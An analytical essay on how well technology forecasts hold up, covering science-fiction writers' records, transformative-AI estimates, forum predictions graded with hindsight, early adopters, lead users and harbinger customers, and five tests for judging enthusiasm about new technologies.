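Karnofsky applied the novelists' record to forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. As far as he could tell, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had mostly guessed without much research, while AI forecasters had surveyed hundreds of researchers, written long reports, considered counterarguments and stated probabilities. He reasoned that if casual guesses came true nearly half the time, careful work should do at least as well. He added that even forecasts as poor as Heinlein's would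 be good enough to justify taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

That last step is an argument about stakes rather than accuracy. Heinlein got one hard forecast in 17 right. A 1-in-17 chance of something enormous may well deserve attention, just as a small chance of bitcoin reaching $10,000 justified paying 91 cents for one, but it doesn't justify expecting the thing to happen.

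Luu replied that work that looks careful is not necessarily careful. He examined a report behind Karnofsky's estimates that gave about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. That figure depended heavily on the future price of computing. The model gave 34% with no further improvement and 88% with free, unlimited computing. Luu thought the people who estimated the price were not experts on chips and had little basis for their number, so the final percentage was no better than a guess, despite the report's length. He thought someone who said 10%, 50% or 80% from intuition would at least be honest about the uncertainty.

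He found all three of those numbers plausible and did not argue that AI would fail to arrive. He objected to the reasoning, and rightly, because a model with one uncertain input can't be more certain than that input. But his stricter grades for Kurzweil and Kaku are weak evidence about AI, because neither of them made forecasts the way Open Philanthropy did. Since 2022, AI has advanced faster in several respects than researchers and participants in forecasting tournaments expected. This supports Karnofsky's view that people should have paid attention, but it doesn't show that the model he relied on was sound.

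### Hacker News and LessWrong

Unlike books, internet forums record the dated forecasts of a whole technical community. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, used a language model to grade decade-old discussions on one such forum, Hacker News. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, describes downloading the 30 articles on the site's front page for each day of December 2015, with all their comments, for a total of 930 discussions. Topics included the founding of OpenAI, the launch of the design program Figma and the troubles of the blood-testing company Theranos.

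He gave each discussion to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and asked it to summarise what had happened since, pick the most prescient and most mistaken comments, and grade individual commenters from A+ to F. His program then averaged each person's grades and ranked the results in a "Hall of Fame". This cost about $58 and took the model roughly an hour, whereas Arb had needed eight weeks to score three writers' predictions.

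Karpathy set out to find the most and least perceptive people, so his ranking does not measure how often the forum as a whole was right. Most comments on a news story contain no forecast, and he did not instruct the model to count those that did. Instead, the model chose which commenters to grade. It also had access to the outcome, and may have given high grades to people who sounded shrewd about a company that later failed, even if they had never said it would fail.

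A place near the top does not prove foresight either, because among many commenters some will get good grades in a single month by luck. Karpathy has published the underlying data, so someone could check whether those who did best in the first half of the month also did well in the second. Grading the same people on discussions from another year would be a stronger test. If the same people came out on top, they would be worth listening to, and finding them with Karpathy's method would have cost about as much as a restaurant meal.

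At the start of the 2010s, LessWrong, the forum whose members heard about Bitcoin early, ran a *New Year's Predictions Thread*. It invited members to forecast the coming year and decade, "when practical with probabilities attached", and drew 446 comments. One member was 90% confident that by 2020 computer-generated people in films would no longer look unsettling to viewers.

Members reviewed the thread ten years later in *2010s predictions review*. One wrote that most of the forecasts seemed "quite wrong" and that others had called them overconfident at the time. Many of the remaining forecasts were for business as usual. The member who had expected bestselling films, books and music to take a much smaller share of revenue admitted being wrong about all three. When someone asked for important events that nobody had foreseen, another member suggested bitcoin. It was a year old when the thread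 began, and hardly anyone had considered it more than an interesting experiment.

The same reviewer also concluded that people should "listen to gwern", meaning Gwern Branwen, who later wrote about the 91-cent coin. The first remark is about the forum's typical forecast and the second is about its best forecaster, so quoting only the second would make the community look much more accurate than it was. Both remarks are one reader's impressions rather than a count. Many members gave probabilities, so someone could still measure their calibration, but the single forecast about films is not enough to judge it.

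Hacker News users made forecasts for the decade in early 2010, and some reread them ten years later when they were making new ones. Rereading a thread turns up striking comments, both prescient and foolish, but it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were on average unless every one is graded. One good comment is also weak evidence that its writer was among the best forecasters.

### Feasibility, dates and social effects

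Luke Muehlhauser summarizes the wider record as showing that futurists are better at forecasting what will be technically feasible than when it will happen or how it will affect society. Arb's data allow a partial check of this, because its staff recorded whether each forecast was about technology alone or about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives figures for all forecasts and for those about technology alone, so the figures for the rest can be found by subtraction. These figures exclude ambiguous cases and near misses.

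| Writer | Right about technology alone | Right about economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers did better on technology. Together, about 51% of their forecasts on technology alone were right, compared with 35% of the rest. The difference is smaller for Clarke, who made most of the forecasts. Arb's staff may also have found it easier to judge a forecast clearly right when it was about a machine than when it was about a social change.

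Kurzweil's scores fit the same pattern. He marked his forecast of glasses that project a picture into the eye as correct because such glasses existed in 2009, while Luu marked it wrong because hardly anyone wore them. Much of their disagreement is about whether a forecast succeeds when the technology exists or only when people use it.

The two forecasts for 2019 that Armstrong's volunteers rated most accurate were both about society. Kurzweil had said that there would still be an underclass and that privacy would still be a major political issue. In both cases he predicted that an old problem would continue, whereas most of the social forecasts that failed were predictions of change.

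The lists are less useful for testing whether forecasters got the timing right. Most of the novelists' forecasts had no clear date, so Arb assigned each one the average time span of the same writer's dated forecasts. Kahn and Wiener gave all 100 innovations the same deadline, and Albright's "Not Yet" grade shows that the judges thought some might still arrive. Kurzweil did give dates, but usually set them too early. One commenter on Armstrong's study noticed in 2020 that several of Kurzweil's forecasts about speech recognition and translation had come true only in the previous few years.

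The summary is therefore accurate as a comparison, at least for social effects, but the more accurate forecasts could still often be wrong. Kahn and Wiener's list was mostly about what engineers and scientists would be able to do, and at least half of its forecasts outside computing and communication had not come true by 2000.

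## When the enthusiasm of early users is evidence

Most people who have to make a decision about a new technology hear about it from an enthusiastic colleague who programs, and have no scored list of forecasts to consult. The more often people like that colleague are just as enthusiastic about technologies that fail, the less their enthusiasm should change anyone's estimate of whether this one will spread.

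### The cases side by side

The table gives the verdict on each case. A timing error is the time from the date the forecaster named, or the date the ten-year rule implies, to the date the predicted event happened.

| Case | Built? | Adopted by most people? | Used as forecast? | Social effects as forecast? | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | Yes | Yes, in the US | Partly | Mostly no | 15 years late |
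| The internet | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly no | Almost none for US users, 5 years late for the first billion, 12 for shopping |
| Video games | Yes | Yes in the US, almost half worldwide | Partly | Mostly no | 26 years late |
| Smartphones and tablets | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | 11 to 28 years late |
| Cryptocurrency | Yes | No | Mostly no | No, except for crime | Almost 4 years late so far |
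| Virtual reality | Yes | No | Partly | No | 4 to 26 years late so far |
| One Laptop per Child | Yes, at almost twice the price | No | Partly | No | Will never meet its 2008 target |
| Linux on the desktop | Yes | No | By a small minority | No | 25 years late so far |
| Linux on servers and phones | Yes | Yes, mostly without knowing it | Few people forecast these uses | For companies more than for individuals | No date |
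| Artificial intelligence | Partly | Not yet | Partly | Too early to judge | Chess 30 years late, a famous mathematical problem 24 years early |

Someone built a working version of almost everything in the table, so the existence of one can't distinguish the hits from the false positives. The social forecasts can't either, because they mostly failed for both. Falling prices don't separate them well, since good VR headsets became cheap and desktop Linux was free. A long delay also proves little, because video games took 26 years longer than the ten-year rule implies, which is as long as supporters of Jaron Lanier's headsets have now waited.

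The clearest difference is in what an ordinary person gained soon after starting. A spreadsheet saved a shopkeeper hours of arithmetic, and a smartphone owner could look at a map in the street. Bitcoin and desktop Linux mostly offered another way to do things that people could already do well enough with a bank card or Windows. VR doesn't fit this explanation, because nothing else gives the same experience, although its users have to shut out the room to get it. One Laptop per Child doesn't fit either, because its customers were government ministers, who would not be using the laptops.

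That makes four false positives and about three explanations, which is a warning sign, because it is easy to find a rule that fits ten cases when you already know how they turned out.

### How much the signal is worth

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has counted the real ones. Suppose that 100 new technologies appear and 10 of them spread widely, so the base rate is 10%. Enthusiasts back 9 of the 10 that spread, but they also back 30 of the 90 that do not. A technology that enthusiasts back therefore has a 9 in 39 chance of spreading, or about 23%.

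Enthusiasts backed nine-tenths of the successes and one-third of the failures, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by one-third, or 2.7. Only one in four of the technologies they backed succeeded, but that is more than double the base rate, so their enthusiasm is worth knowing about.

A list of famous hits reveals only the 9 in 10. To see how little that settles, keep the nine hits and change the number of failures that enthusiasts also backed:

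| Failures backed, out of 90 | Chance that a backed technology spreads | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 in 12, or 75% | 27 |
| 30 | 9 in 39, or 23% | 2.7 |
| 81 | 9 in 90, or 10% | 1 |

In the top row, a school should start planning as soon as it hears enthusiasts talking. In the bottom row, enthusiasts get excited about nearly everything, so the school can learn nothing from their excitement.

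The likelihood ratio can be applied to other base rates. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 2.7 gives 2.7 to 9, which is the same 23%. Equally strong enthusiasm would raise a technology's chance of spreading from 1% to less than 3% if only one in a hundred spread, and from 50% to 73% if half did. So it matters where the candidates come from. Analysts had already thrown out most of the weak ideas before technologies appeared on Gartner's hype-cycle charts, where perhaps 40% came to nothing, but nobody does that on a hobbyists' forum.

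A lack of enthusiasm is the stronger signal in this example. Only one of the 61 technologies that enthusiasts ignored went on to spread, which is less than 2%. A company could use that to decide what it can safely ignore. But the calculation assumes that enthusiasts missed only one success in ten, and Chris Dixon's list of technologies that began inside large institutions suggests they may miss more. If they had missed four in ten, an ignored technology would have had a 6% chance of spreading.

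*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, argues that correctly predicting an extreme success can be a sign of poor judgement, so the person who did it may not be a better guide than the crowd. Denrell and Fang derived this from a formal model and found results consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts published by the *Wall Street Journal*. Huge successes are rare, so someone who weighs the evidence carefully will seldom predict one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to do so. In the invented example, a person who predicted that all 100 technologies would change the world would have been right about all ten successes, and you would need to see the other 90 forecasts to judge that person's accuracy.

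### Lead users

Some early users seem to be good guides to what a market will want. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, calls them lead users. They have a need months or years before most of the market does, and they gain a lot from meeting it. The definition doesn't mention enthusiasm or require lead users to invent anything, but many do invent, because they can't wait for a manufacturer. In earlier research, von Hippel found that users developed 82% of the commercial scientific instruments he studied.

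Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, tested the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect the chips in an electronic product. They first phoned companies and asked for the engineer whom colleagues consulted about difficult problems. These engineers convinced them that the important trend was companies fitting more components onto each board. They then surveyed 136 users about the boards they were designing and how satisfied they were with their software.

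Twenty-three percent of the companies had written their own software, though suppliers had said that few customers would write anything so complicated. One company had spent more than 25 person-years on it. Urban and von Hippel grouped the answers statistically and identified 38 respondents as lead users, who designed denser boards than the others and were less happy with the products on sale. Of these lead users, 87% had built their own system, compared with 1% of the rest.

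Experts from five lead-user companies then met to specify the best system they could. Urban and von Hippel allowed only features that at least one of the companies already had working, to stop the experts from asking for the impossible. They described this system to a broader sample of users, along with the best commercial product and a system that one lead user had built for designing curved boards, which fit into odd spaces such as the inside of a telephone handset. These users compared all three with the system they already had.

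The group's design was the first choice of 78.6% of the sample, while 4.9% chose the best commercial product. Users still preferred the design when it cost twice as much. Lead users liked the design a little more than the others did, but about four-fifths of the others also put it first. Only 6.5% chose the curved-board system, even though a lead user had invented it too. That system solved a real problem, but one that few other people had.

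The study is limited because people rated one-page descriptions and didn't buy anything. Urban and von Hippel also didn't ask a group of ordinary users to design a competing system, so they couldn't tell how much of the design's appeal came from using lead users.

Gary Lilien and colleagues (2002) studied 3M, the American manufacturer of tapes, adhesives and medical supplies. They compared 5 funded ideas that teams had developed with lead users with 42 that other teams had developed using the company's normal methods. The average lead-user project was expected to bring in $146 million a year after five years, compared with $18 million for the average conventional one. A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but these were forecasts rather than sales, and five ideas are very few. One of the researchers, Mary Sonnack, also worked at 3M and had promoted the lead-user method there.

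This research supports a narrower rule than Dixon's, because lead users have a job to get done, while his engineers spend their weekends on whatever interests them. Dan Bricklin was a lead user when he thought of the spreadsheet, because thousands of managers had the same problem he did. Most members of the Homebrew Computer Club wanted a computer mainly because they liked computers, so their enthusiasm was much weaker evidence than Bricklin's of what an office would buy.

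### Customers whose approval is a bad sign

In *Harbingers of Failure*, Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that a new product is more likely to fail if certain customers buy it early. They followed 127,925 customers of an American convenience-store chain through more than ten million transactions, and used sales records from 111 stores to see which new products lasted. They counted a product as a success if the stores still sold it three years after its launch, and 40% of the 8,809 new products met that standard.

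The researchers split the products by launch date. They used the earlier ones to calculate what share of each customer's new-product purchases were flops, then looked at who bought the later ones in their first 15 weeks. To avoid counting the same success twice, they left out products that came in several colours or flavours.

Sales to customers who had mostly picked survivors raised a new product's chances, while sales to those who had mostly picked flops, whom the researchers called harbingers, lowered them. A harbinger's enthusiasm therefore has a likelihood ratio below 1. People who had bought Diet Crystal Pepsi, a clear cola that failed, were more likely to have bought Frito-Lay's lemonade, which failed too.

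A product's chance of success fell by about 31% when the harbingers' share of its sales rose from 25% to 50% and total sales stayed the same. The fall was 56% when the researchers defined harbingers by flops they had bought at least three times. In another calculation, when half of all sales went to the customers with the worst records, the predicted chance of success fell from 40% to less than 1% as sales rose from zero to 100 units. When half went to the customers with the best records instead, the same increase in sales raised the predicted chance to 72%.

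These figures overstate how well the method predicts. Anderson and colleagues also tested it on products they had not used to fit the model. Guessing that every product would fail was right 54% of the time. Knowing total sales raised this to 55%, and knowing who had bought the product raised it to 61%. The six extra points from knowing the buyers would be useful to a retailer with thousands of new products a year, but the predictions would still be wrong 39% of the time.

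The likely explanation is that harbingers have unusual tastes. They also bought more of the established products that hardly anyone else wanted. They bought new products only slightly earlier than other people did, on average 26.8 weeks after launch compared with 27.9.

Unusual taste seems to extend beyond groceries. Simester, Tucker and Yang (2019), in *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure*, found whole zip codes whose residents tended to buy products that failed. The same households also bought unpopular items from a separate clothing retailer, according to the American Marketing Association's *Where Your Customers Live Can Predict Product Success*. They gave money to congressional candidates who were less likely to win, and their house prices rose more slowly than those in neighbouring zip codes. Simester and colleagues followed households that moved and concluded that people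 with such tastes mostly choose to live in the same places, rather than picking them up from their neighbours.

### Customers who find hits early

If some people reliably pick flops, there may also be people who reliably pick hits. In *Forecasting success via early adoptions analysis* (2017), Rossetti, Milli and colleagues looked for them among 70,000 British users of the music site Last.fm and 620,000 customers of Italy's largest supermarket chain. They called an artist or product a hit if it kept gaining new listeners or buyers, and a flop if most people who ever tried it did so early.

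A small group of people had mostly adopted hits before they peaked. The researchers used these people, and others who mostly chose flops, to forecast the success of new artists from two months of listening and of new groceries from four weeks of sales. When their method predicted a hit, it was right 77% of the time for music and 78% for groceries, compared with 64% and 55% on shuffled data, in which each person's choices were random. The method identified a little over half of all the hits.

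Being early was not enough. A standard definition of innovators is the first 2.5% of people to adopt something. When Rossetti and colleagues based their forecasts on that group alone, they failed to predict a single hit. The useful information was in what the early adopters had chosen before. (Their definition of a hit is a generous one, since an obscure band whose small audience kept growing would count.)

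### From groceries to technology

None of this proves that technical enthusiasts have good or bad taste. MIT Sloan's *What is a harbinger of failure?* suggests that people who bought Google Glass and Amazon's Fire Phone early might be harbingers of failure, but the study did not test this. Duncan Simester, one of its authors, said at the time that he wasn't sure where else the pattern would hold.

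There are good reasons for caution in comparing technology enthusiasts with grocery shoppers. Unlike a bottle of lemonade, a headset or a phone may improve so much that people who rejected the first version buy the fifth. Computer enthusiasts also do more than shoppers to improve a product for the next customer, because they write programs, answer beginners' questions and make a network more useful by joining it. And a shopper may try dozens of new groceries in a couple of years, but few people live through more than a dozen or so technologies as important as the internet, which is too few to establish a personal track record.

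The problem of unrepresentative early buyers applies to technology too. Geoffrey Moore, a marketing consultant, argued in *Crossing the Chasm* (1991) that many new technology products fail after a promising start because the first buyers are enthusiasts and visionaries, while later buyers want to avoid risk. If he is right, early sales can reflect how many enthusiasts there are rather than how many people want the product.

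In *Four marketing lessons from the sad fate of Crystal Pepsi*, Baskin advises companies to find out whether the people who like a new product also liked earlier flops, even unrelated ones. Similarly, you could ask a programmer who recommends a technology what they were excited about ten years ago. They will remember the successes more readily, so their old forum posts are a better source than their answer.

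### Five tests

The cases and the research suggest five questions to ask about a technology that enthusiasts like. Each would have helped people judge some of the cases above but misled them about others.

#### Do people use it, or only hold it?

This test works well for bitcoin, which most owners hold as an investment. An observer who ignored the price and counted purchases made with bitcoin would have seen no sign that it was replacing ordinary money.

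The same test would have given the wrong answer about home computers in 1984, when many sat unused. The observer would have had to look in offices instead. A technology passes if some large group keeps using it, even if it isn't the group enthusiasts had in mind.

It also matters who the users are. Anderson and colleagues found that repeat purchases by harbingers, customers who tend to buy products that flop, were an even worse sign for a product. Daily use by people with no special interest in a technology is much better evidence than daily use by enthusiasts, which shows only that the technology suits enthusiasts.

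#### Will other people come to share the need?

In 1979, any business with a budget shared Bricklin's need for a table that recalculated itself, and was paying someone to redo the sums by hand. The keenest users of desktop Linux, by contrast, wanted to read and change the software on their own computers. Most people would have had to learn to program before they shared that need.

Urban and von Hippel consider what to do when lead users like a product that other people don't. The others may need time, or they may never want it. One hopeful sign is that both groups judge products by the same qualities and give them similar weight, because then the others only have to understand the new product to like it. A bad sign is that the product appeals only to people with a characteristic that most of the market lacks.

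They also suggest that a product has wider potential if experts like it more than beginners do. This test would have given the wrong answer for Linux, which programmers liked much more than beginners did. Experts' preference for a product is a hopeful sign only if most users will eventually become experts. Circuit-board designers get better at their jobs, but most people who write letters on a computer never become programmers.

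#### Is there a visible path of improvement?

In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans says he thinks two common arguments about inventions that look like toys have no predictive value. One is that they don't work, so they will fail. The other is that people always laugh at important inventions, so they will succeed. Evans replies that people have also laughed at plenty of things that deserved it. He asks instead for a theory of why the invention will get better and why people will change what they do.

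He compares the Wright brothers' aeroplane with the Bell Rocket Belt, a device from around 1960 that a person wore to fly. The aeroplane flew only about 200 metres, but nothing in principle stopped it from improving quickly, and six years later Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The Rocket Belt flew for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel per second. Engineers could already calculate in 1962 that a half-hour flight would need nearly two tonnes of fuel, far more than a person can carry.

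A path can also be visible but long. Evans says that anyone could have worked out that faster chips would one day make a pocket computer like Apple's Newton useful, but the right conclusion in 1993 was to work on something else for a while. The test gives the right answer for the Newton if one also asks how long the path is.

The test leaves out whether people will want the improved product. VR manufacturers followed a visible path to better and cheaper headsets, but most people still didn't want one. Evans does ask who would use a product if it became very cheap and very good, though he admits that nobody can draw an engineering chart for that.

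A technology can also stop improving, or appear to, before it reaches its goal. Evans suggested driverless cars might be an example, because the last 10% of the problem might take 90% of the effort. Driverless taxis have since carried passengers on millions of paid trips, though only in some cities, so he was right about the effort but perhaps too pessimistic about whether it would succeed.

#### Do the speakers gain if others believe them?

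People with a stake in a technology would probably sound enthusiastic whether or not it was going to succeed. This pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1, which makes their enthusiasm weaker evidence, though they may still be right. Marc Andreessen's firm already had money in Bitcoin companies when he compared Bitcoin to the early internet. Readers could still check his arguments, but his confidence was very little extra evidence.

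Applied too strictly, this test would have excluded one of the best forecasts of the internet. Vinton Cerf's reputation depended on the network, yet his forecast of the number of American users was almost exactly right. He gave a number and a date, so anyone could compare his forecast with the network's growth up to then.

People may also misjudge their own work even when no money is involved. Quality Digest reports research in which creators were better than managers at predicting whether an innovation would succeed, except when the innovation was their own. This suggests asking engineers about other people's projects rather than their own.

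#### Is the forecast about the device or about society?

Nicholas Negroponte is useful for this test because he made both kinds of forecast about computers and the internet. His date for the first billion internet users was only five years off, but he was wrong to predict the end of nationalism. His engineers built a cheap laptop, but it did not improve children's education.

Someone who believed Negroponte's forecasts about devices and doubted his others would mostly have been right, and the same is true for most of the other forecasters. The exceptions are mostly warnings that came true, such as Licklider and Taylor's about unequal access, Mark Weiser's about tracking and Timothy May's about crime. These could come true without anyone changing their aims, whereas the hopeful forecasts more often required teachers, voters or officials to behave differently. But Robert Metcalfe's warning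 that the internet would collapse was wrong.

#### Using the tests together

In principle, each test could have its own likelihood ratio. Suppose, again with an invented number, that successful technologies pass the test of use three times as often as failures do. Passing it would then raise a technology's chance of success from the earlier example's 23% to 47%. Passing a second test of the same strength would raise it to 73%.

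This works only if the tests are independent, and often they aren't. Many people played the cryptocurrency game *Axie Infinity* to earn tokens. Even at its peak, when it seemed to clearly pass the test of use, that use depended on the same speculation that made its promoters unreliable. Treating the number of players and the promoters' confidence as separate evidence would have counted the effect of that speculation twice.

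Nobody has measured how well these tests work. They come from cases whose outcomes are known, so they fit those cases. It would be more convincing to apply them now to fifty things that hobbyists are working on, write down a probability for each, and check the results in ten years. That would also provide real data for the invented table.

### When enthusiasts make their forecasts come true

Alan Kay is often quoted as saying that the best way to predict the future is to invent it. This is an objection to treating enthusiasm as evidence at all, because if programmers predict that a technology will spread and then spend ten years building it, their success may show effort rather than foresight.

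Forecasts sometimes help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. From the 1990s, chip companies published shared plans with target dates for each improvement, and their equipment suppliers worked to those dates. A company that fell behind the forecast expected to lose customers to one that kept up. The forecast thus helped coordinate the work that made it come true, although it could not have done so if the improvements had been physically impossible.

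For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether enthusiasts foresaw the demand for a technology or created it. A school that wants to know whether its pupils will need computers can use hobbyists' enthusiasm in either case, as long as it is a reliable signal. The difference matters more to someone who wants to hire enthusiasts as forecasters. Suppose that, in the invented example, 4 of the 9 successes that enthusiasts backed spread only because enthusiasts had worked on them. Without that work, 5 of the 39 technologies they liked would have spread (13%), compared with 6 of all 100 (6%). Enthusiasts would still have shown some foresight, but less than we would infer from the original 23%.

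Building a product also achieves less than the objection implies. Enthusiasts built VR headsets, a laptop for poor children and a free desktop operating system, and in each case most people chose not to use them. Meta spent billions on VR without changing that. Even finishing a product on time is difficult. *Identifying challenges in crowdfunded product development* examined 144 Kickstarter technology campaigns that had met their funding goals to make a physical product, and at most 32% delivered it on time.

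The belief that something will succeed affects its price most directly when people can buy and resell it, as Nakamoto noticed about Bitcoin. Belief can't make a spreadsheet program succeed in the same way, because the program has to be useful to customers who have never heard the forecast.

About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing and communication came true, though they did not help build the technology. This suggests that anyone who follows the same trends as enthusiasts can foresee some of what they do.
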